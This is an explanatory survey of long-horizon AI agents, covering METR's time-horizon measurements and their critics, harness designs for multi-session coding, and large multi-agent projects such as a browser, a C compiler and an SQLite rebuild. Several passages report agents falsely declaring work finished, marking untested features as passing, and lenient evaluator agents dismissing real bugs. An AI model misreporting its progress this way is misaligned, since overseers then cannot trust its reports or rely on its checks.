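Suppose that an agent makes fatal mistakes at random and at a constant rate, so that each hour of human work in a task carries the same risk. To finish a two-hour task, the agent has to get through one hour and then another, and its chance of doing both is the one-hour chance squared. In general,

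*p* = (1/2)^(*t* ÷ *h*).

Setting *p* to 0.8 gives *t* = *h* × log 0.8 ÷ log 0.5, or 0.32 × *h*. With a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the 80% horizon would be 3.9 hours, more than three times METR's figure. The next table compares this model with METR's curve, using a *β* of about 0.6, which fits both of METR's horizons for Opus 4.6.

| Human time for the task | Success with a constant failure rate | Success on METR's curve |
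|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 99% | 91% |
| 1 hour | 94% | 81% |
| 4 hours | 79% | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 25% | 40% |

METR's curve is flatter than a constant failure rate would predict, because the agent fails more of the short tasks and fewer of the very long ones. Claude Opus 4.5 had shown the same pattern. METR's statement on that model, quoted in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, puts its 80% horizon at 27 minutes, whereas a constant failure rate would imply 93. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model with a much shorter 50% horizon, had a slightly longer 80% horizon of 32 minutes.

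The most likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in how hard they are for an agent. It may fail a short task that includes something it can't do, yet finish a long one made up only of things it does well. Repeated runs support this. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt were a coin flip, all six runs of a task would agree only about 3% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. A model's runs on a task all had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% they would expect if runs were independent and the chance of success depended only on how long the task takes people.

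Trying again therefore helps less than it would if every attempt were an independent coin flip, in which case three attempts would produce at least one success 87.5% of the time. With GPT-5's split, and assuming that the mixed third are coin flips, three attempts raise the success rate only from 50% to about 63%, because a third of the tasks fail every time. The evidence also fits poorly with METR's original explanation. If agents failed mostly by losing track during a long series of steps, results on the same task should vary more from one run to the next. Obstacles specific to a task seem to matter more, at least for the models of 2025 and 2026.

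The curve is weaker evidence than the repeated runs, because the fitting method makes it look flatter than it may be. The logistic formula gives an agent almost no chance of failing a trivial task. Agents occasionally fail one anyway, and the fit can only accommodate those failures by flattening the whole curve. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to passes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 and the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. The 80% horizon was then more than a fifth of the 50% horizon, much closer to the constant-rate model's ratio of 0.32. Errors in the human times also flatten the curve, because they mix easy and hard tasks at every recorded length.

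With data this noisy, different formulas can also give similar answers. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler (2026)* fitted both METR's logistic curve and the exponential decline implied by a constant failure rate to models' results on a collection of mathematical programming problems. The two methods ranked the models in nearly the same order and gave similar time horizons. The paper recommends treating a time horizon as a summary of results on one set of tasks, not as a measurement of how a model's reasoning breaks down.

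### Witkin's objections

The harshest published criticism is Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, which argues that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. One of its objections is that the tasks are unrealistic, because a program can score all of them, very few penalize a single mistake, and none requires dealing with other people or agents. METR had acknowledged these limits in the original paper and rated its tasks on 16 signs of messiness. No model at that time succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, which Witkin thinks should have been the headline result.

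METR agrees with much of this. It calls its tasks much cleaner than most paid work and reports that agents do substantially worse when their work is judged as a whole rather than by an automatic score. Evidence from inside companies also supports the objection. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 its agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such data to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart are far too high. The objection is a convincing reason not to read "12 hours" as a day and a half of any office job. It is a weaker argument against the trend, since METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, though from very different starting levels.

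Witkin also suspects that models have seen some of the answers. Of the 35 groups of related tasks Witkin identified in the main part of the original suite, 11 had public solutions and another 10 had public task descriptions. METR later tested this by leaving out all public tasks, about 15% of the enlarged suite. For most models, the 50% horizon changed by only 5 to 10%, so memorized answers can't account for much of the trend. The exception was Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell from 12 hours to 7.2, almost entirely because of a few AI research tasks. On one of these, it had a 100% success rate, while Opus 4.5 had scored zero. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR considers the scores legitimate because Opus 4.6 is also strong on similar tasks elsewhere.

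The remaining objections concern the people METR timed. Witkin calculates that the original estimates rested on about three successful attempts per task, mostly by engineers from the professional networks of METR's staff. METR paid them by the hour, which could reward slow work, but according to Witkin, it also gave the fastest person on each task a bonus equal to the hourly rate times the average time people spent on it. At $100 an hour on a task that took four hours on average, working an extra hour would earn $100, while finishing first would earn a $400 bonus. The incentive to go slowly would therefore mostly affect people who didn't expect to finish first.

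The small sample is a more serious problem. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of the task's true length, and 80% of the expert estimates are within a factor of four. If every person were twice as slow as a typical engineer, all the horizons would be twice as long as they should be and the doubling time would not change. But an error that grew with task length would distort the trend, and METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or longer. METR thinks most of the longest times are probably too high, because the most extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated.

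### Equal multiples of time are not equal steps in difficulty

METR's chart has a logarithmic scale, so a rise from 3 minutes to 30 looks the same as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested whether the two steps are equally hard for an AI. They used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time. They treated the 26 models as the students and METR's 228 tasks as the questions.

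METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises by the same amount whenever human time doubles. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight-line relationship with a curve that could bend but not go down. The curve came out nearly straight over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks that take people much longer are hardly any harder for a model. Difficulty therefore rises much less between 3-minute and 30-minute tasks than between 30-minute and 5-hour tasks. The curve also predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than the straight line did, on all 12 measures they used.

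The correction mostly affects older models. The estimates change most for six models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates fall outside METR's original confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the two methods give nearly the same estimates. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted each model's estimated ability on a suitable scale, without converting it to human time, the points almost coincided with METR's horizons. METR's chart thus seems to track the models' ability on these tasks well, but the conversion of that ability into minutes is doubtful.

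Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, goes further and argues that no existing measure of AI has equal steps like those on a Celsius thermometer. On that view, even a perfectly straight line on METR's chart would not show that capability grows exponentially. The argument does not affect the claim that the horizon doubles every few months, because that claim concerns only task length, but claims that one model is a bigger leap than another are harder to defend.

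### The update of November 2026

Nguyen and Fithian warned that difficulty might not keep rising in a nearly straight line on tasks of more than 30 hours. METR extended its suite the following month, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the new evaluation on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review, METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding.

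Longer tasks let METR measure models like Mythos Preview, but it is harder to establish how long people take to complete them. Timing several experts on a task that takes weeks would be very expensive, so METR has to rely more on estimates, which its own analysis found noisier than timings. The weaker results on judgment also limit what the main trend can show, because a program can check most of METR's original tasks. Developers train models heavily on such work, so the horizon may grow faster on those tasks than on work that no program can check.

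## Late 2025 to 2026: keeping one agent on course for hours or days

By late 2025 the best agents could finish tasks that take a person several hours, but jobs that filled the context window several times over still tended to go wrong. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes what happened when Claude Opus 4.5 ran in a loop with only a broad request, such as building a copy of the claude.ai website. The agent tried to build everything at once and often ran out of room in the middle of a feature. The next session had no memory of the first, so it had to guess what the half-written code was for and spend much of its time getting the basic site to work again. Later in the project, a new session would see that a lot had been built and declare the job done. Agents also marked features as finished without trying them in a browser, so later sessions built on code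 with hidden bugs.

Models recall information less accurately as their context grows, even before the window is full. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* calls this "context rot" and gives two causes. The model relates every token to every other, so a context ten times as long has a hundred times as many pairs to process. Models also train mostly on short texts, which gives them less practice at connecting distant passages. The decline is gradual and varies between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also began wrapping up its work early as it neared its own estimate of its context limit, a behavior Anthropic calls "context anxiety".

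### Compaction

The simplest remedy is to shorten the history. When a Claude Code session nears its limit, the harness sends the history to the model and asks for a summary. The model keeps design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details, and drops repeated messages and old command output. The agent then continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. A lighter form of compaction deletes only old tool results, much as SWE-agent did in 2024.

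When an agent summarizes its context, nobody knows what it will need later. Suppose an agent learns early on that a program counts time in seconds, and the summary omits this. Hundreds of steps later, the agent may write code that uses milliseconds. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) formalizes this problem. The agent compacts its context before the next question arrives, so it can't choose what to keep with that question in mind.

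Repeated compaction makes this worse, because each new summary includes a summary of the previous one. If each pass had a 90% chance of keeping a given detail, the detail would have a 66% chance of surviving four passes and a 3% chance of surviving 33. *TraceLab* (2026), which analyzes records of real coding sessions, found at least one compaction in 9.7% of them. Those sessions averaged 3.7 compactions, and the top 1% had 33 or more.

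In *CliffCompaction*, Nguyen, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue that a mostly accurate summary is risky because the model treats it as complete and doesn't reopen the files. Their method deletes text instead of rewriting it. It keeps the original task, the most recent turns and any tool result of up to 500 characters, and drops longer results. It cuts each older tool call down to its name and main details, so the agent can repeat the call if it needs the result again. At the next compaction, it discards the previous excerpts. The table compares this method with summarization on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of difficult command-line tasks, using the model Kimi K2.6.

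| Compact when the context reaches | Solved with summaries | Solved with excerpts | Cost per task, summaries / excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 58.4% | 61.4% | $0.24 / $0.24 |
| 16,000 tokens | 55.5% | 61.4% | $0.26 / $0.19 |
| 8,000 tokens | 43.0% | 50.0% | $0.60 / $0.25 |

With its full context and no compaction, the model solved 59.2% of tasks at $0.40 each. The result shows that on these tasks the agent can do without most of its history. It doesn't show that a long history does harm, because excerpts beat the full context by a margin within the noise. The method probably works because the code is still on disk. A decision that exists only in the conversation would be lost after two compactions, which matters more on a job that lasts for days.

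Developers can also train models to cope with compaction. OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on November 19, 2025, and *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) describes it as the company's first model trained to work across several context windows using compaction. Codex compacts the session whenever it nears the context limit, until the task is finished. OpenAI reported internal runs of more than 24 hours, though The Decoder noted that it gave no details of the work. OpenAI also did not explain the training. Reinforcement learning presumably suits the problem, since an attempt is more likely to fail when a summary omits something important.

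*AutoCompact* (2026) offers some evidence that such training helps. Forcing a model to compact at 16,000 tokens lowered its score on SWE-bench Verified by 1.6 percentage points. Under the same compaction, a version trained with reinforcement learning scored 3.9 points higher than the untrained one, though some of that gain may come from extra practice at coding. Weaker agents may need this training most. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of data-analysis agents, found that compaction barely changed how the most thorough models worked, but the share of long, repetitive runs rose from 11% to 23% among models that tended to stop early.

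A harness can also make compaction reversible. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that keeps a complete log of the session outside the context window. The agent can look up events that a summary left out, but only if it detects that something is missing.

### The initializer and the progress file

Anthropic's harness of November 2025 relied more on files than on summaries. The first session, which Anthropic calls the initializer agent, set up the project for later sessions to build. It expanded the user's request into a list of features, each with test steps and a mark showing whether it passes. For the claude.ai copy, the list had more than 200 features, all initially marked as failing. The initializer also created a progress file, made the first commit and wrote a script that starts the application.

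Every later session starts with an empty context window and follows the same routine:

1. Check the current folder, then read the progress file and the recent commits.
2. Read the feature list and choose the most important feature that still fails.
3. Run the start-up script and check in a browser that the basic functions work. Repair anything broken before adding to it.
4. Build the chosen feature and test it the way a user would.
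5. Mark the feature as passing, commit the code and add a note to the progress file.

The initializer and the later "coding agent" are the same model in the same harness with the same tools. Only their opening instructions differ.

Suppose the job is a shared shopping list, and the initializer has written three features. The table shows the marks as the work proceeds.

| Feature | After setup | After session 1 | After session 2 |
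|---|---|---|---|
| Add an item, reload the page and still see it | failing | passing | passing |
| Tick off an item and see it move to the bottom | failing | failing | passing |
| Share the list with a second user | failing | failing | failing |

In session 1, the agent builds the form for adding items. It adds "milk" in the browser and the word appears, but it vanishes when the agent reloads the page, because the page never sent it to the server. The agent fixes this, tests again and changes the mark. It then tidies up a little, commits the code and leaves a note:

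```
Session 1: Adding items works and survives a reload (browser test).
After the test, renamed the database column "name" to "label".
Next: ticking off items.
```

Session 2 begins with no knowledge of any of this. The agent reads the note, starts the application and tries to add an item as a basic check, but gets an error. Using the likely cause given in the note, it searches the code and finds one query that still uses the old column name. It fixes the query, repeats the check and only then builds the second feature. The application now looks complete on a single screen, but the third feature is still marked as failing, so the agent in the next session has a reason to continue.

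The routine depends on the agent keeping accurate records. Anthropic told it to change only the marks in the list, and stored the list as JSON, a structured data format, because the model was less likely to overwrite JSON than an ordinary text document. Testing in a real browser greatly improved the results, but the agent couldn't see the browser's pop-up alerts through its testing tool, and features that used them tended to have more bugs. The method is also slow. According to the guide to *autonomous coding*, a packaged version of Anthropic's demonstration, each coding session takes 5 to 15 minutes. At one feature per session, 200 features would take 17 to 50 hours.

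### The Ralph Wiggum loop

A cruder method had already appeared in July 2025, a one-line script by the developer Geoffrey Huntley that gives a coding agent a file of instructions and restarts it with the same file whenever it stops. Huntley named it after Ralph Wiggum, a character in *The Simpsons* who keeps going whatever happens to him. Each session begins with a fresh context window, and its only memory of earlier sessions is what they left on disk. In Dev Interrupted's *Inventing the Ralph Wiggum Loop*, Huntley presents the loop as a way to manage context rot and avoid compaction.

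A loop that restarts the agent also needs a plan to determine what the agent does next. *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, a talk by two Anthropic engineers (Prabaker and Wilson, 2026), describes a version that breaks the job into features and gives each session one of them, which is close to the initializer pattern. A Claude Code plugin with the same name as the loop instead keeps one session going with compaction, and the harness sends the agent back to the task when it tries to stop too soon. The plugin stops after a set number of rounds or when the agent states that the work is complete, though the agent may misjudge this.

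*LoopsBench* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested several kinds of loop on 112 long programming jobs drawn from university course projects, series of pull requests and published research code. Each job consists of parts that build on earlier ones, and the tests for the earlier parts still apply as the agent moves on. Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code completed 17% of the jobs by itself and 25% when an outer loop kept sending it back to the unfinished parts. Most of the other models improved by a similar proportion, though the extra rounds also gave the models more computing time.

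Li and colleagues compared four loops in detail. The plain Ralph loop did worst, completing 8% of the jobs. Features in Claude Code and Codex that hold the agent to a stated goal completed 18% and 21%, and a Claude Code feature that hands parts of the job to other agents completed 24%. These results are for particular configurations, so the type of loop may not explain the whole gap. All four setups also sometimes broke parts that had worked earlier, on average 0.13 to 0.36 times per run.

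### Separating the builder from the judge

In the initializer pattern, the agent that builds a feature also decides whether it passes. This is a weak point, because agents asked to assess their own work tend to praise it, even when a person would find it mediocre. For a later harness, Anthropic therefore divided the job among three agents, each with its own instructions:

- The *planner* turns a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. It leaves out most technical detail, since a mistake there would spread through everything built afterwards.
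- The *generator* builds the application. In the first version, it worked on one feature at a time, in stages called sprints.
- The *evaluator* opens the running application in a browser, clicks through it, looks for bugs and grades the result.

Before each sprint, the generator proposed what it would build and how to test it. The evaluator objected to anything vague or missing, and the two exchanged files until they agreed. If the finished work fell below the threshold for any criterion, such as functionality or code quality, the sprint failed and the generator received a list of faults.

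The evaluator is also a language model, and it was lenient by default. Early versions found real bugs, dismissed them as unimportant, and approved the work. The developers read its logs, found judgments they disagreed with, and rewrote its instructions over several rounds. They found this much easier than making the generator critical of its own work. They also tried showing the evaluator the generator's record of its work, but Prabaker and Wilson preferred to keep it hidden because the generator's misplaced confidence could influence the evaluator.

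In one trial, Anthropic asked for a program for making retro video games. A single Claude Opus 4.5 agent produced a plausible-looking editor, but the games didn't work. Characters appeared but didn't respond to the keyboard. The three-agent harness planned 16 features in ten sprints, with 27 test criteria for the level editor alone, and produced playable games. They were still far from perfect, and one level had a wall too high to jump over. The run took about six hours and cost about $200, more than 20 times the cost of the single-agent run.

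This single demonstration doesn't isolate the effect of the judge, because the harness run also had a more ambitious plan. Anthropic doesn't report what a single agent would have done with $200 and instructions to keep testing. The evaluator's logs are better evidence that a separate judge helps. A later version of the harness built a music production program in about four hours for $124. The evaluator found that the user couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button didn't record anything, both of which the generator had missed. But the evaluator couldn't hear, and the music composed by the program's built-in agent was poor.

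### OpenAI's 25-hour run

OpenAI has shown how far a single agent can get with good files and frequent checks. In OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*, an employee describes giving GPT-5.3-Codex an empty repository and asking it to build a design tool. The agent ran for about 25 hours without interruption, used about 13 million tokens and wrote about 30,000 lines of code. It worked from four documents:

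- a specification, with the goals, the limits and the conditions for calling the job finished;
- a plan, divided into milestones with a set of checks for each;
- working instructions, which told the agent to follow the plan and not to widen the scope;
- a status file, with progress, decisions and known problems.

The agent ran its checks after each milestone and had to fix any failures before moving on. The finished tool let several people edit a drawing at once, comment on it, restore earlier versions and export the design as code. OpenAI calls the result testable but not ready for production.

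The figure of 13 million tokens is surprisingly low. If a single session grew by 2,000 tokens a step and the agent reread all of it each time, it would reach that total after only about 114 steps, and each step would have to average 13 minutes to fill the running time. The count therefore probably leaves out most of the repeated reading of cached text. The running time is also hard to interpret because OpenAI doesn't estimate how long a person would have needed, and one successful run isn't enough to show how often the method fails.

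### Fresh sessions against one growing session

Two papers from August 2026 compare such harnesses with simpler ones that use the same model. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides a job into rounds. In each round, a manager reads a record of what is complete and writes one subtask. An executor with a fresh context window has up to 30 minutes to carry it out. An auditor, which can look at the results but not change them, checks what the executor actually did. The record changes only on the auditor's evidence, and the harness discards the executor's history.

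Ma and colleagues compared their full system, which used Claude Code as the executor, with an ordinary Claude Code session. Both ran on Qwen 3.7-Plus, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, where the researchers work. One of the tests, WeaveBench, consists of 114 jobs that involve both typed commands and desktop programs.

| Benchmark | One growing session | LongHorizon-Harness | Change in tokens used |
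|---|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench | 51.8% | 80.7% | 2.3 times as many |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 69.7% | 77.2% | 24% fewer |

The Terminal-Bench result is more informative about coding, and extra computation can't explain it, because the better harness used fewer tokens. One WeaveBench run shows how a growing history can hurt. In the single session, the agent recognized that a dialog box wasn't responding but kept returning to it for more than 400 steps. In the other harness, the record listed the evidence still missing, and later executors went straight to collecting it. The gain on a third benchmark, OSWorld 2.0, is harder to interpret because the new harness could use typed commands, while the published baseline worked only through the screen.

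On 17 WeaveBench tasks involving games, the harness raised Qwen's average token use from 10.7 million to 34.3 million per task but lowered Claude Opus 4.7's from 16.5 million to 11.1 million. Both models scored higher with the harness. Ma and colleagues suggest that Claude, the stronger model, satisfied the auditor in fewer rounds.

The comparison doesn't show which part of the harness helps, because it tests the fresh context, the written record and the auditor together. *OneDayAgent* (Zheng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the effects of a harness's parts, though on everyday office and study tasks rather than programming. Its harness can divide a request into subtasks, each of which receives earlier results but not the full history. It can also check the final product against the original request and fix any faults. The researchers switched these two parts on and off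 over 104 tasks, using the Chinese model GLM-5.2.

| Version | Average score (0 to 1) | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 0.771 | 27.6 |
| Subtasks only | 0.804 | 38.1 |
| Final check only | 0.804 | 29.7 |
| Both parts | 0.821 | 53.6 |

The final check raised the score as much as the subtasks did, and it added two minutes instead of ten. Adding the subtasks to the check raised the score by less than two points and nearly doubled the time. These differences are small given that there were only 104 tasks and another language model graded them, and the simplest version beat the full one on 12 tasks. Compaction stayed on throughout because some tasks failed outright without it. It occurred in 35 tasks, and Zheng and colleagues found almost no relationship between the number of compactions and the score.

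These results support independent checking more clearly than they support fresh sessions. Compaction seems to reduce capable models' performance only slightly on jobs of about an hour. It may do more harm on jobs lasting several days, because summaries have more time to drift, but neither paper tested anything that long.

### Parts that stronger models no longer needed

Each part of a harness makes up for something the model does badly, so a better model can make that part useless. Anthropic had to clear the context window between sessions for Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the model tended to finish too early and compaction didn't fix this. Claude Opus 4.5 largely stopped doing this, so the resets became what Anthropic calls "dead weight". The developers then ran the generator as one continuous session with automatic compaction. Prabaker and Wilson say this change came one model later, with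 Opus 4.6.

This is compatible with Anthropic's statement in November 2025 that compaction was not enough even for Opus 4.5, because Anthropic was describing an agent given little more than a one-line request. The later harness dropped the resets but kept the plan, the sprints and the evaluator, so the model still had plenty of help in staying on course.

The sprints were removed next. With Opus 4.6, the generator worked coherently for more than two hours without having the job divided for it, and the evaluator inspected the application after the build instead of after every sprint. Long feature lists also became somewhat less attractive. Wilson says the earlier initializer could write hundreds of detailed features and so commit later sessions to its design mistakes.

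When Anthropic's developers first tried to simplify the system, they removed too much at once. The results got worse, and the developers couldn't tell which part had mattered, so they began removing one part at a time. They kept the shared files, and they kept the planner because the generator built a smaller application without it. The evaluator still helped with work at the edge of the model's ability, but it had become an unnecessary expense on easier jobs.

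## 2026: teams of agents working on one codebase

Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator mostly took turns, so only one agent changed the code at a time. During 2026 developers ran many agents at once on the same codebase, with 16 in one project in February and a thousand in another by November. Ordinary products gained this ability too. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes a Claude Code feature from February in which a lead agent hands parts of a job to other agents that work in parallel.

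Dividing a job among agents can make it faster, since ten agents can fix ten unrelated bugs at the same time. It also reduces how much each agent has to keep in its context window. Lin, who builds agent teams at Cursor, the company behind the code editor, suspects in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that this second benefit matters more. An agent that does a large job alone has to keep the overall goal, its place in the plan and the details of the current piece in one window. In Lin's experience, it either loses track of the goal or does the piece badly. In a team, an agent that only plans doesn't fill its window with details, and an agent that only writes code can use its whole window for one piece.

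Dividing a job among agents also reduces rereading. In the earlier example, where each step adds 2,000 tokens to the history, one agent working for 400 steps reads 160.4 million tokens. Four agents working for 100 steps each would read 40.4 million in total, or 10.1 million per agent. With caching, their input would cost about $24 instead of $72. But this assumes that the agents don't need to read any of the same material or fit their work together, which is rarely true of software.

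The main difficulty is combining the agents' work. Agents usually work on separate copies of the code and merge their changes afterwards, which often leads to merge conflicts. Changes can also merge cleanly and still break the program, for example when one agent renames a function and another adds a call to it under the old name. The number of pairs of agents whose changes could conflict grows with the square of the team's size, from 120 pairs among 16 agents to 499,500 among 1,000. Agents that have no information about each other may also duplicate work.

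### Cursor's web browser

Cursor ran into most of these problems when it tried to build a web browser from scratch at the start of 2026. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes the designs that failed. The first was a single agent, Claude Opus 4.5, which lost track of what it was doing, got stuck on details and announced success far too early.

The agents in the first real team had equal roles and no leader. They shared one file that recorded who was doing what, and an agent had to lock the file before changing it so that no other agent could change it at the same time. Agents held the lock for too long or failed to release it, so 20 agents slowed to the output of one to three. Lin tried a version without locks, which reduced the waiting but not the confusion. With no agent responsible for the whole project, the agents also avoided difficult work and made small, safe changes.

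Lin then gave the agents separate roles. A planner wrote the plan, an executor handed out tasks to workers, and a judge decided whether to go another round. This worked better, but each round took as long as its slowest worker, and the plan couldn't change until the round ended. When Lin merged the planner into the executor to fix this, the executor had too much to do. It went to sleep at random, did the workers' jobs itself and reported that it had finished when it hadn't.

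The final design had only two roles. A *planner* owns a goal, breaks it into tasks and writes no code. If the goal is too big, the planner starts subplanners that own parts of it, and these can start subplanners of their own. A *worker* does one task in its own copy of the repository, then sends its planner a report on what it did, any concerns and where it departed from the instructions. Workers never communicate with each other, so each new worker adds only one line of communication, to its planner, instead of one to every other agent.

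For a time the system also had an integrator, an agent that checked and merged all the workers' changes. With hundreds of workers, it became a bottleneck. The team peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour, which would leave a single integrator 3.6 seconds for each. Lin removed the integrator and let workers merge their own changes.

Lin also stopped requiring every commit to be correct. Under that rule, one typo could halt the whole project, because many agents would leave their own tasks, rush to fix it and overwrite each other's fixes. When Lin allowed a few errors to remain, an agent usually fixed them soon, and the number of errors stayed small and roughly constant. As a result, someone has to clean up a copy of the code before each release.

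The final system ran for a week without help and made about 10 million tool calls, roughly 17 a second. It produced a browser that mostly ran but, as Lin later wrote, fell far short of polished software. Some faults came from the instructions. The agents spent time on obscure features because Lin had asked them to implement the web's specifications without saying which parts mattered, and they used outside libraries in a browser that was meant to be built from scratch. The first version's architecture couldn't grow into a full browser.

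Days before Cursor's project, Willison had predicted that somebody would build a browser mostly with AI by 2029. In response to the project, he conceded that this date might be three years too late. He had called existing conformance suites, the public tests of whether a browser follows web standards, the "cheat code" for building one.

### Anthropic's C compiler

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a much simpler team from February 2026. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, asked 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to write a compiler for the programming language C. A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run, and this one had to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The agents wrote it in Rust without internet access.

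Each agent ran in an endless loop, like Huntley's Ralph loop, and chose its own next task without a planner. To claim a task, it wrote a small text file, for example `parse_if_statement.txt`, into a folder called `current_tasks` and sent it to the shared repository. If two agents claimed the same task, the repository rejected the second file, and the slower agent had to pick another task. When an agent finished, it merged the others' changes into its own copy, sent back the result and deleted its file.

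These lock files worked with 16 agents, while Cursor's lock had failed with 20. The models differed, but the lock design probably explains part of the contrast. Cursor's agents all waited for one file, whereas Carlini's had a separate file for each task and competed only when they chose the same task. Git, the version-control program behind the repository, then determined which agent got it, so the agents didn't need to understand locking. Merge conflicts were still frequent, but Opus 4.6 could usually resolve them.

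Carlini himself worked mostly on the tests. Agents could spend hours on a full test run, so the harness offered a quick version that ran 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent always got the same sample, so it could notice when it had broken something, and the samples varied between agents so that the team as a whole covered everything. Carlini also gave some agents standing jobs, such as removing the duplicate code that other agents regularly produced.

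While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. But the kernel counted as one huge test, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. The team made no more progress than one agent would have.

Carlini got them moving again by using GCC, an established C compiler, as an oracle:

1. Compile a random selection of the kernel's files with Claude's compiler, and all the others with GCC.
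2. If the kernel works, Claude's compiler handled its files correctly. Choose another selection.
3. If the kernel fails, move some of Claude's files over to GCC and try again, until only the faulty ones are left.

If one of 64 files is faulty, repeatedly halving the selection finds it in six rounds. Because the selections were random, the agents found different bugs and could fix them in parallel. Some files failed only when combined with another, and the agents needed a further technique to find these pairs.

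After two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the team had written a 100,000-line compiler that could build a working Linux kernel for three types of processor. It also compiled the game Doom and passed 99% of most compiler test suites. The project cost just under $20,000, or about $10 a session. The agents wrote 140 million tokens. At ten tokens a line, the finished compiler is about a million tokens long, so they wrote roughly 140 times as much as they kept. Most of the rest was presumably reasoning, commands and code that later sessions replaced.

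The compiler has serious limits. Even with every optimization on, it produces slower code than GCC does with none. On ordinary PC processors, Linux starts in an old 16-bit mode and allows only 32 kilobytes for the code that runs in it. Claude's compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so it calls GCC for this step. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones. Carlini added stricter automatic checks on every commit, but the problem returned when the remaining shortcomings were being fixed, and he concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of the model's ability. Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed, according to Willison (2026).

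### Cursor's SQLite rebuild

In July, Cursor gave a redesigned team of agents a job that its old team had struggled with: rebuilding SQLite, a widely used database engine, in Rust. The agents had only the 835-page manual, without the source code, the program itself, its tests or internet access. Cursor then scored the result with a test suite from the SQLite project that contains millions of queries with known answers. The agents didn't know the suite existed.

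Lin compared the old and new teams using the same models and a four-hour limit. At four hours, the new team passed between 73% and 85% of the suite, depending on the models, while the old team passed between 11% and 77%. All the new team's runs eventually reached 100%. The old and new runs differed most with Grok 4.5, and Lin had to pause the old one within two hours.

| Runs with Grok 4.5 | Old team (under 2 hours) | New team (4 hours) |
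|---|---|---|
| Merge conflicts | more than 70,000 | fewer than 1,000 |
| Conflicts in the worst file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Packages in the program | 54 | 9 |

The old team made 68,000 commits in that time, about 70 times the new team's rate, and had at least one conflict for every commit. In the worst case, 1,173 agents had edited the same file. Much of the activity was agents undoing or repeating each other's work, so the commit rate that had looked impressive in the browser project is a poor measure of progress.

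Duplicate design was the old team's worst coordination failure. Two planners unaware of each other would build the same thing in different ways, and the old run ended up with three separate packages for SQL, the database query language. The new planners make design decisions themselves instead of leaving them to workers, and must make sure they don't decide the same question in two branches of the plan. They record each decision in a shared document, and code that relies on the decision contains a compiler-checked reference to it. If two documents contradict each other, another agent merges them, and the result reaches the dependent code through the references.

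Cursor made other changes for problems that human teams rarely have on this scale:

- Workers in a merge conflict tended to overwrite the other agent's change or give up their own, so a neutral agent now resolves conflicts for both sides.
- Some files attracted so many small additions that they became slow to merge. A worker can report such a file, and the system then blocks new commits to it until another agent has split it up.
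- Agents hesitated to touch central code even when it needed to change. They may now break it on purpose if they leave a comment with the reason. Every part that relied on the old version then fails to build, and the agent that gets the error finds the comment and adapts its own part.

The agents also keep a folder called the Field Guide, whose index the harness loads into every new agent's context. They decide what goes in it, and the only rule is a limit on its length. The guide is meant to record what surprised one agent, since a model's weights don't change during the job and the next agent would otherwise be surprised in the same way. Lin calls the early results promising but doesn't measure the guide's effect separately. The comparison of old and new teams tests all the changes together.

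The new team's programs were also much shorter. With Claude Fable 5 as planner, both teams eventually passed the whole suite, but the old team used 64,305 lines of engine code and the new team used 9,908. This is good evidence that coordination affects design quality as well as speed.

The choice of models barely affected quality but changed the cost almost eightfold. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did everything. In another, Claude Opus 4.8 did the planning and Composer 2.5, a cheap model made by Cursor, did the rest.

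| Planner / workers | Workers' cost | Remaining cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 / GPT-5.5 | $9,373 | $1,192 | $10,565 |
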